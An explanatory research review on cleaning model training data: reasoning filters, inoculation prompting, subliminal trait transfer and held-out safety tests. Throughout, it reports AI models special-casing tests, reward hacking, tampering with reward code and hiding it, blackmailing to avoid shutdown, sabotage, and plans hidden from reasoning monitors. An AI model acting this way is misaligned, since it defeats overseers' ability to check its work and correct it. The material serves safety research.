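Developers can have the judge read the reasoning as well as the program. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a filter, which scored the quality of both the reasoning and the answer and kept only samples with the maximum score on all five measures. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* instead has a judge score the reasoning and the response separately for harm, then uses the scores to decide how much each part counts in training.

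For the coding model, such a filter should drop examples in which the model plans to special-case the tests, not every example that mentions a test. Dropping every example that mentioned the tests would have removed half of the 146, including reasoning in which the model noticed a wrong test and deliberately ignored it, which is what developers want. Dropping only the examples with a stated intention to pass the tests would have left about 99, though some of those intentions were probably innocent too.

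Nobody in that study tested a filter on the reasoning, but one of the researchers predicted that a filter that halved the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

The reasoning may also fail to show what the model is about to do. In some of the runs by Golechha and colleagues, the model worked on an honest solution in its reasoning and then cheated anyway. This happened more with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, though they compared only a few runs. A filter on reasoning would accept such text, so unstated intentions would be more common in the examples it keeps than in the original set. If developers repeat the filtering, they could produce a model that plans the same cheats but no longer writes the plans down.

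Rewriting keeps more of the data. A second model could replace a plan to special-case a test with a sentence noting that the test is wrong, and leave the program unchanged. Developers could also keep the original text but exclude the suspicious sentences from the loss, as Slinko and colleagues did with wrong steps.

The effect of rewriting a model's reasoning depends on the purpose of the rewrite. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a model to rewrite reasoning so that a reader could predict the answer to a related question. This makes the reasoning a better guide to behaviour, including bad behaviour. If a model cheats, an accurate rewrite of its reasoning would mention the cheating.

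### Changing the prompt used in training

The GPT-4o-mini experiment shows that the same answers can have opposite effects under different training prompts. Developers can use this by training with a prompt that makes the bad behaviour more expected than the prompt they used to collect the answers did.

| Prompt during sampling | Prompt during training | Expected effect on ordinary behaviour |
|---|---|---|
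| Encourages cheating | Neutral | More cheating, as in GPT-4o-mini |
| Discourages cheating | Permits cheating | Less cheating (recontextualization) |
| Any, with cheats left in the data | Requests cheating | Model learns less of the cheating (inoculation prompting) |

Recontextualization replaces the steering prompt before training with one that permits cheating, rather than just deleting it. If the model learns to write honest programs even with this prompt, it should also write them when the prompt does not mention cheating.

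Inoculation prompting is for data that still contains the bad behaviour. Suppose a special-cased program gets through the filter. The model would write such a program 20% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time when instructed to. In the toy model with one adjustable number, each example pushes the model towards special-casing in proportion to $1-b$, where $b$ is the current rate. The push is therefore eight times as strong under the ordinary prompt ($1-b=0.8$) as under the instruction ($1-b=0.1$).

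*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls this "explaining away". It measures the strength of an inoculation prompt $s$ by how much more likely the prompt makes an answer $y$,

$$A(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x, s) - \log p(y \mid x),$$

where $p$ is the model before training. If $A$ is large for the bad answers, the prompt already accounts for them and the model has less reason to change its default behaviour.

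Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a problem close to that of the coding model. They fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programs that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. Each training prompt included an instruction to hard-code the answer, which they removed at test time. These models wrote more correct programs and cheated less than models trained on the same data without the instruction. With two of the four such instructions they tried, the trained model did better than the original model, although every training example was a cheat. The researchers think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the language C#, worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and testing does not by itself explain the result.

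The method also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. But small changes in the wording of the instructions could greatly affect the results. In the sycophancy experiment, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that draws out the most bad behaviour before training. In four of their five cases, the amount of bad behaviour a prompt drew out correlated with how well it worked (0.57 to 0.90). In the fifth, with Qwen 2, no prompt drew out any cheating before training, so the rule couldn't help choose between prompts.

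Inoculation prompting only requires developers to know what the unwanted behaviour is, whereas a filter also has to identify which examples are bad. Adding the prompts to clean data did little harm in these experiments, although the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions. Early results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

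Results from reinforcement learning are less consistent, partly because researchers have used inoculation for two different goals. One is to stop the model from learning to cheat. The other is to let it cheat during training but prevent broader misalignment.

The evidence for the first goal is weak. The 2025 study of Qwen3-4B, in which the model could redefine the function that ran its tests, also tested several inoculation prompts. With the prompts removed, some trained models rarely cheated while others cheated almost all the time. The prompt that best prevented cheating also reduced programming skill the most.

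For the second goal, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models told that cheating was acceptable still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny found the same in Llama 3.3 70B, whose misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues did not find a clear benefit, and their highest misalignment scores on two tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. However, they did only one run per prompt, on a 7-billion-parameter model, and used settings they later found produce less misalignment in the first place.

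Jose and Stastny also tried to get the same protection without changing the prompt. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Teaching the model to approve of reward hacking when asked evidently did not have the same effect as explaining the behaviour in the prompt during training.

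According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

A model that associates bad behaviour with an instruction may still behave badly when given that instruction again. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on five sets of harmful advice under a prompt calling it a "malicious, evil assistant". Its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

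Even a harmless prompt can trigger the unwanted behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used the same evil-assistant prompt when training GPT-4.1 on insecure code. The model later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, including one describing it as "maximally truth-seeking". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did this. In another experiment, prompts that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt also brought back the unwanted behaviour.

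Kwon and colleagues found that a prompt was more likely to do this when the model's internal activity under it closely resembled its activity during the inoculated training, whereas similar wording was a poor predictor.

Self-generated data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same instruction included. Before training, they discarded every answer containing a word that starts with "a", because training a model on its own unfiltered outputs would hardly have changed it. When the instruction was present at test time, about 12% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 22% after training on another model's wrong answers. Harmless variants of the instruction had no effect on the self-trained version. A similar comparison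 showed a large benefit for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B.

Adding clean examples can narrow the set of triggers. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used varied ordinary prompts for a group of training examples they were confident were clean, and the inoculation prompt for all the others. The clean group was 5% of the data, but they repeated it until it made up a quarter of the training. In all six experiments, the bad behaviour appeared less often under ordinary prompts than when every example got the inoculation prompt. On average, the models also kept more of the desired behaviour.

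This lets developers use the examples that a filter rejects, and it is also a reason to make the filter strict. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that bad examples in the clean group made the unwanted behaviour much more common, while clean examples in the inoculated group did little harm. Developers of the coding model could therefore use a filter that misses few bad programs, even if it wrongly rejects many good ones, because the rejected programs would still help to teach programming.

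Users could still type the inoculation prompt, so Africa and Holmes replaced it with a new token that they removed before deployment. They compared this with the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues on several tasks, including one where three models learned from hard-coded programs. Without any special prompt, both methods left hard-coding at 4–6% on new problems, compared with 87–98% without inoculation. The clean examples that both methods add may explain part of the difference. The table shows how often the models hard-coded when asked to in English.

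| Model | Before training | English inoculation prompt | Removable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 76% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97% | 80% | 74% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 40% | 81% | 10% |

The token helped a lot with Qwen and OLMo but little with Gemma, which already complied with such requests almost every time. It failed to prevent sycophancy and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. In their tests on dangerous sports advice, an attacker with access to the model's weights could find odd strings of text that brought back much of the behaviour in Gemma and some of it in OLMo, but not in Qwen.

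## Traits carried by harmless-looking text

A filter that checks every answer and all of the reasoning can still let a trait through, because text can carry a trait without mentioning it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. They gave a model a trait, had it write text on an unrelated subject, and removed every reference to the trait. A second model trained on that text acquired the trait.

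### Learning to like owls from numbers

In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt to tell a model, called the teacher, that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything except numbers in the right format. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), this removed 23–38% of the data. Cloud's team then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, called the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the owl prompt.

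*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Code and written-out mathematical reasoning also transmitted traits. A teacher model that had become broadly misaligned through fine-tuning passed on its misalignment through lists of numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

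The preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, according to Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Owls*. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a readable message about owls, which a different model should have picked up too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) recounts that shuffling the numbers within the answers also destroyed the effect.

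Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences instead of numbers. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as software updates. One judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a second judge rejected only about 2% of those the first had accepted. Training on 10,000 paraphrases raised a student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with training on paraphrases by a teacher without the animal prompt. Preference for elephants and wolves rose only 2 to 3 points, and the gain for owls could be due to chance.

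Paraphrases of insults to the animal worked about as well, adding 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Nobody checked the paraphrases systematically by hand, so small differences in meaning are possible.

### Why imitation moves the weights

Let $\theta$ be the student's weights and $\theta + \Delta$ the teacher's, where $\Delta$ is small. To first order, the teacher gives an answer $y$ the probability $p(y \mid x)\,(1 + \Delta \cdot \nabla \ln p(y \mid x))$, where $p$ is the student's own distribution. If the student takes one small fine-tuning step on the teacher's answers, the average direction of that step is

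$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\bigl(1 + \Delta \cdot \nabla \ln p(y \mid x)\bigr)\,\nabla \ln p(y \mid x).$$

The 1 in the brackets contributes nothing, because a model's own outputs give an average gradient of zero. To see whether the remaining part points towards the teacher, take its inner product with $\Delta$:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\bigl(\Delta \cdot \nabla \ln p(y \mid x)\bigr)^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher on average, and it moves partly towards the teacher whenever the two models assign different probabilities to answers. This is true whatever the text is about. A fixed filter does not necessarily prevent it, because the surviving answers keep the relative probabilities the teacher gave them. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a similar derivation for a student that copies the teacher's numerical outputs directly.

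This argument assumes that both models start from the same weights, that the teacher's weights have changed little since then, and that the student takes one small step. It also doesn't determine which of the teacher's traits the student picks up. Cloud and colleagues prove the more specific result that, to first order, such a step cannot make the student worse on the loss used to train the teacher. Strictly, neither argument applies to the owl experiment, where the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt.

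In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how a preference passes to the student when the teacher gets it from a prompt. They found that the animal prompt acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the teacher's vector while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

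A toy model shows how numbers and owls can become linked. Suppose one weight $w$ raises the log-odds of naming an owl by 2 and shifts the log-odds of 500 different numbers by 0.1 each. Each number also has its own weight, which affects nothing else. The teacher has $w = 1$, and all the student's weights start at zero. The student learns to match the teacher's number frequencies by taking small gradient descent steps on the squared error in the log-odds. It ends with $w = 0.83$, and so with most of the teacher's owl preference. If $w$ affected only one number, it would end at 0.01, because the student would mostly adjust that number's own weight. In a different model, the weight that shifts these numbers might not affect the odds of naming an owl.

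Real training takes many steps, and the one-step argument doesn't guarantee that later steps help. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student learned to copy three of the teacher's outputs unrelated to digits, using only images of random noise. It reached 55% accuracy on real digits, where guessing gives 10%. The training steps were almost perpendicular to the direction that improves digit recognition, but 78% of them had a small component in that direction. When the researchers removed this component, accuracy stayed at 10%.

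### When retraining is at risk

For a model trained on its own current outputs, $\Delta$ is zero and there is no hidden trait to pick up. In principle, the filter can still have odd side effects. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers, without a teacher, and changed the models' favourite animal by choosing which numbers to leave out of the loss. But they chose those numbers by predicting how each one would affect the models' answer, and an ordinary filter would be unlikely to make a similar selection by accident.

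Steering prompts reintroduce the effect, because the owl-loving teacher is just the original model with a steering prompt. A prompt telling the coding model to be honest might therefore pass on some honesty even through ordinary-looking programs, which would be welcome, but a prompt that encourages cheating could pass on cheating in the same way.

The most dangerous case is retraining a clean checkpoint on the outputs of a later, affected model. If the coding model's developers restart from a checkpoint without the special-casing habit, but train it on filtered programs from the later model, $\Delta$ includes whatever made the later model special-case. Even perfectly filtered data may then push the checkpoint towards the habit. The same programs also directly train it to write honest code when a test is wrong, and the theory does not determine which effect is stronger.

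Old outputs that developers mix into the training data to protect other skills carry a similar risk. Training on poems sampled from an early version of the coding model could make the current version slightly more likely to special-case again, even though the poems contain no code.

Vo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had it continue number lists, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists that passed a format filter. That copy wrote the numbers for the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers mentioned owls every time, the first generation 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

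The trait faded, but more than half of it remained after one restart. These rates come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced many usable lists. Vo and colleagues also cite work by Roe and colleagues in which seven traits mostly faded or held steady over repeated restarts, even though the training text showed them openly.

### From owls to cheating

Special-casing is more complicated than liking owls, since it depends on the task. Dubiński and colleagues tested several complex traits. In one experiment, they steered a Qwen model to cheat at a chess task it could win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board. Students trained on the steered model's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers.

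In another experiment, the teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on number lists, the student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's name.

Both students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the sampled text used in filtered retraining. But text alone also transmitted a skill. After training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, compared with 26.6% after training on the original model's answers to the same instructions.

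*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a related effect in synthetic data for AI agents. Which model generated the data and how it was prompted affected the student's traits, even though the data was filtered for harmful actions. A similar effect may explain why misalignment persisted in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment after they removed the cheating episodes.

### Transfer between different models

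Later work has found that traits can transfer between a teacher and student with different starting weights, though usually much more weakly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia and OLMo models, choosing pairs with the same or different starting weights and pretraining data. They trained students on number lists under many settings and counted how many runs succeeded, meaning that the student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than any control student did. The last column covers only the successful runs.

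| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A few transfers between different models were large. The biggest gain for a pair with different starting weights and data order was 61 points.

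Part of the signal seems to lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies. This kept 40–92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. The Pythia result is hard to reconcile with Cloud and colleagues' finding that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, since shuffling also preserves their frequencies. The models differed in size and training, which may explain the discrepancy.

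Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that preferences could pass between different base models, but only weakly.

Ordinary text can transmit a preference between model families more strongly than numbers can, perhaps simply because it still contains faint references to the preference after filtering. Feng and colleagues cite investigations that found such references, which people and judges could often spot.

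### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Most experiments on open models have used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition,

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, and the rank $r$ limits how many directions the change can use.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was strongest at a middle LoRA rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning, and argued that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's updates separately.

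Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak at a middle rank, but only when they used the same learning rate for every rank. Low ranks need a higher learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

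Both papers report that full fine-tuning transmits little from small datasets, but they disagree about whether LoRA is necessary. The evidence favours Feng and colleagues' view that it is not, because their fully fine-tuned student strongly acquired the preference from 500,000 lists. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model. Both groups also got transfer without an adaptive optimiser.

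Feng and colleagues argue that LoRA matters because it is a form of regularisation, a constraint that favours simpler changes to a model. Other forms had the same effect. With penalties on large weight changes, a rank-256 student acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student without them. More distinct examples also strengthened transfer, while repeating 10,000 examples up to 40 times had a much smaller effect. In the toy model, changing one shared weight is a simpler way to fit many numbers than adjusting each one separately, which may explain these results.

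The reported figures show what is possible more than what is typical, because they come from the learning rate that gave the most transfer in each setting. Still, developers who restart from a clean checkpoint should not assume that a small update is safe, or that a larger filtered dataset is safer.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to have a model from a different family write the examples, because transfer between families is usually weak. However, such examples can be less useful for training. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a small Qwen model gained most from training on its own outputs and least from training on those of another family. The clean checkpoint is a better choice if it can write enough good programs, because its outputs contain no difference to imitate.

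Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each example and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. With these records, developers could at least see where the risk lies. Records are easy to keep for samples that developers draw themselves, but text collected from elsewhere may come from a model that is related to the student without the developers knowing.

Testing the generator works only for traits that developers think to test. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can appear in the student as a different, related one, which sometimes came through more strongly than the teacher's own. A teacher's test score is also an imperfect guide to what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues gave two teachers almost equally strong preferences, training one on documents that stated the preference at the start and the other on documents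 that stated it at the end. The first teacher transmitted much less of its preference.

Tests can also miss a trait in the student. Nief and colleagues trained a student with Qwen's default system prompt. It named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one. The original model named them 8.9% of the time. Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation students never mentioned owls when given an empty prompt, but their internal activity had shifted in the same direction as the teachers'.

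Developers who know the trait can use inoculation prompting or remove the corresponding vector from the model's activity. For unknown traits, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method called STIFLE. One teacher model writes datasets for several different tasks, and developers fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each. A trait that the teacher puts into every dataset should change the weights by about the same amount each time, while changes from task-specific skills should vary.

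If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ is the matrix of variances and covariances across the datasets, STIFLE estimates the trait's direction as

$$\hat u \propto S^{-1} \bar\Delta.$$

Suppose four datasets change the weights by 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and by 10, 10, 2 and 2 along a skill's direction. The average change is six times as large for the skill. But dividing each average by the variance of the changes gives 100 for the trait and about 0.4 for the skill, so the estimate lies almost entirely along the trait's direction.

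Egan and colleagues tried this on animal preferences with ten kinds of task, including number lists, code and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. With the right amount of removal, the preference disappeared and the model kept its performance on the task. Pushing the model much further along the same line made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which could reveal a trait nobody had thought to look for.

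The STIFLE experiments used only one 7-billion-parameter model, with rank-8 LoRA and traits that the teacher had in every task. STIFLE also returns a direction even when there is no trait, so developers have to examine what the direction does before removing it. Special-casing would be harder to remove than a preference for a favourite animal, because the method assumes that a trait is consistent across tasks and unrelated to the skills they teach. Special-casing appears only when a test is wrong, and it may be tied to the skill of making programs pass tests.

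## Testing whether the behaviour is gone in new situations

After two rounds, the coding model might special-case in only 0.3% of its answers to new tasks with faulty tests. But these tasks are the same kind it was trained on, and users will give the model many other kinds of work. Developers therefore need a held-out evaluation, whose prompts differ in kind from the training prompts. In Anthropic's work on blackmail by Claude models, for example, results on familiar and unfamiliar prompts differed.

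### Filtering out the blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic put models from several developers into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reading a company's emails learns that a man is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic designed the dilemmas so that the models had no ethical way to reach their goals, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

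The main test in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) averaged results from three scenarios, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. To remove this misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, sampled the model's responses, and used a judge to keep only those in which it resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these transcripts (30 million tokens) lowered the rate only to 15%.

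The improvement was probably small because most of what the model learned from the training scenarios failed to carry over to the test scenarios, even though the two sets were very similar. A poor filter is an unlikely explanation. According to the odds formula, a judge would have to miss about 63% of the bad transcripts to produce such a small improvement, but Kutasov and colleagues report that every transcript in the dataset showed a refusal. Filtering by the score of a preference model, the reward model from Claude's ordinary training, worked even worse. The researchers think its scores were a poor measure of good behaviour in such situations.

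The researchers then added steering prompts during sampling, filtered the responses as before, and removed the prompts for training. The best prompt told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to act openly within established rules, and to leave final decisions to humans. This reduced the rate to about 3%, and increasing the data to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The differences between datasets were similar when they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

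The model resists temptation in both the steered and the unsteered transcripts, but it gives different reasons. In one unsteered example, an AI that inspects ships analyses its own goals at length before refusing to sabotage a competitor, and mentions integrity in a single sentence. In a steered example, the model explains that changing performance data would be falsification, and plans to object openly to the unfair comparison. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples work better when they include good reasons for the behaviour. (They had turned off the model's private reasoning, so these reasons were part of the visible response.) The experiment does not rule out that the steered responses also carried some of the prompt's influence in less visible ways, as training on number lists can pass on a preference for owls.

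### Training on advice

In the researchers' best dataset, a user faces a dilemma and asks the model for advice, usually about a reasonable goal that the user could reach by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The dataset contained no temptations for the model itself. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automatic defence should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains the risks on both sides, and suggests faster approval for measures that are easy to reverse.

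The researchers made this dataset in six steps:

1. They split Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
2. They generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted a prompt for each scenario.
4. Claude reviewed the prompts and made them more realistic.
5. Claude answered under a steering prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
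6. Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

With only 3 million tokens, this dataset reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Without step 4, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without step 6, it was 19%, barely better than with no training.

The 3% figure is for the smaller set of steered temptations, though several press accounts attribute it to the advice dataset. The mistake probably comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the post, which mentions the 3% and soon afterwards says the advice data produced "the same improvement". Both versions also call the advice data 28 times as efficient, a figure that matches a comparison with the 85-million-token dataset, which gave about 1%.

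The 19% result also shows that changing the kind of prompt was not enough by itself. Without the final rewrite, the advice data did worse than the plain filtered temptation data, even though its answers came from a steering prompt. The temptation datasets did not get the same rewrite, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of prompt works better when the answers are equally good.

Training another model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced its blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

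In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tried the advice approach on small open models. They had first trained on examples of failed and successful attacks, but the defences worked poorly against new attacks. They then had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 advice conversations and stories, filtered them, and used them to train small add-ons to the models. Although none of this text contained a harmful request, the add-ons made the models more resistant to attacks spread over several messages and almost stopped them from leaking embarrassing information in tests similar to Anthropic's. This is evidence that the approach works outside Anthropic, though the examples were written by a much stronger model than the ones being trained.

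### How a test loses its value

Training on temptations lowered the misbehaviour rate on the temptation tests, but not on Anthropic's held-out audits, in which an automated system looks for many kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of these audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained it on the temptations, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. (The two models differ in other ways too.)

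Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in each of 50 kinds of situation, and the developers test only one kind. If training fixes only that kind, the measured rate falls to zero, but the average across all 50 falls only to 19.6%. The developers also can no longer use the test to detect the fault, which remains in the other 49 kinds.

The blackmail tests gave a useful warning about Claude's safety training. Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in that training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Training on scenarios like the blackmail tests could hide this gap without closing it. The researchers still consider it sensible to train directly against a narrow fault, such as one particular jailbreak.

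A held-out test also becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between datasets. If they try twenty variants and keep the one with the lowest score, they are partly selecting for luck and for changes that help only on that test. Kutasov and colleagues compared many variants on their temptation tests, so the separate audits are more convincing evidence. The coding model's developers should likewise set aside some tests that they don't use to choose the data, the filter or the number of rounds.

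Anthropic later looked for other failures in simulated workplaces. Despite progress on blackmail, it found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person standing in for someone else.

Kutasov and colleagues saw similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, so the improvement can't be credited to supervised fine-tuning. They used supervised fine-tuning mainly because it made experiments faster. They worked mostly with two sizes of Claude model and don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Good advice data would not make up for a faulty reward that taught the coding model to special-case.

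### From flattery to reward tampering

An earlier paper, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), tested whether removing a mild kind of misconduct also removes a more serious kind. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to a copy of its own training code, including the part that calculated its reward.

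The researchers never trained the model to change the code that computed its reward, but it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never changed the code in 100,000 trials.

Training the sycophancy away made reward tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it. General harmlessness training made no significant difference. The set-up was artificial, since the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training and gave it a private place to plan. Even so, the result means developers should test for serious behaviours such as reward tampering as well as mild ones such as sycophancy.

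The tampering was also rare enough to be easily missed. At a rate of 45 in 32,768 (0.14%), a test with 1,000 trials would have had about a 25% chance of finding no cases.

### What zero observed cases can show

If a model misbehaves with probability $b$, it gives $n$ independent clean answers in a row with probability $(1-b)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $b$ gives the 95% upper limit:

$$b_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

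This is called the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning against treating zero cases as zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It also describes the rule's use in medicine, where a small trial without complications does not show that a treatment is free of them.

| Clean answers, no bad ones | Highest plausible rate | Bad answers in 10 million uses at that rate |
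|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clean results are informative about common faults but not rare ones. A model that shows the behaviour on 1% of prompts would produce a clean result on 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time. At a rate of 0.1% it would do so 59% of the time, and at 0.05% it would do so 77% of the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes these two rates.

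The limits also assume independent answers. Suppose the 1,000 answers consist of ten for each of 100 tasks. Answers to the same task tend to resemble each other, and with $m$ answers per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

A correlation of 0.1 makes the 1,000 answers equivalent to about 526 independent ones and raises the upper limit to 0.57%. If the model either always or never special-cases a given task, the correlation is 1, which leaves only 100 independent observations and raises the limit to 3%. Kaur treats this formula as an approximation and recommends statistical models that include the correlation directly.

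Finding no special cases is even weaker evidence if the judge makes errors. If the judge randomly misses a share $m$ of special cases, the upper limit on their true rate rises to about $3/(n(1-m))$. With a miss rate of 50%, finding none in 1,000 answers is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. If the judge accepts every lookup table, checking more answers can't set a limit on how often they occur. The final test therefore needs a different grader from the filter.

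Showing that one model is better than another takes even more data. Kaur calculates that developers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

Published results often leave out what readers need for these calculations. Kaur gives the example of *Claude 2's model card*, which reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The developers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported 0% does not establish a count of zero unless the report also gives the number of trials and how it rounds.

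### Estimating rates too low to observe

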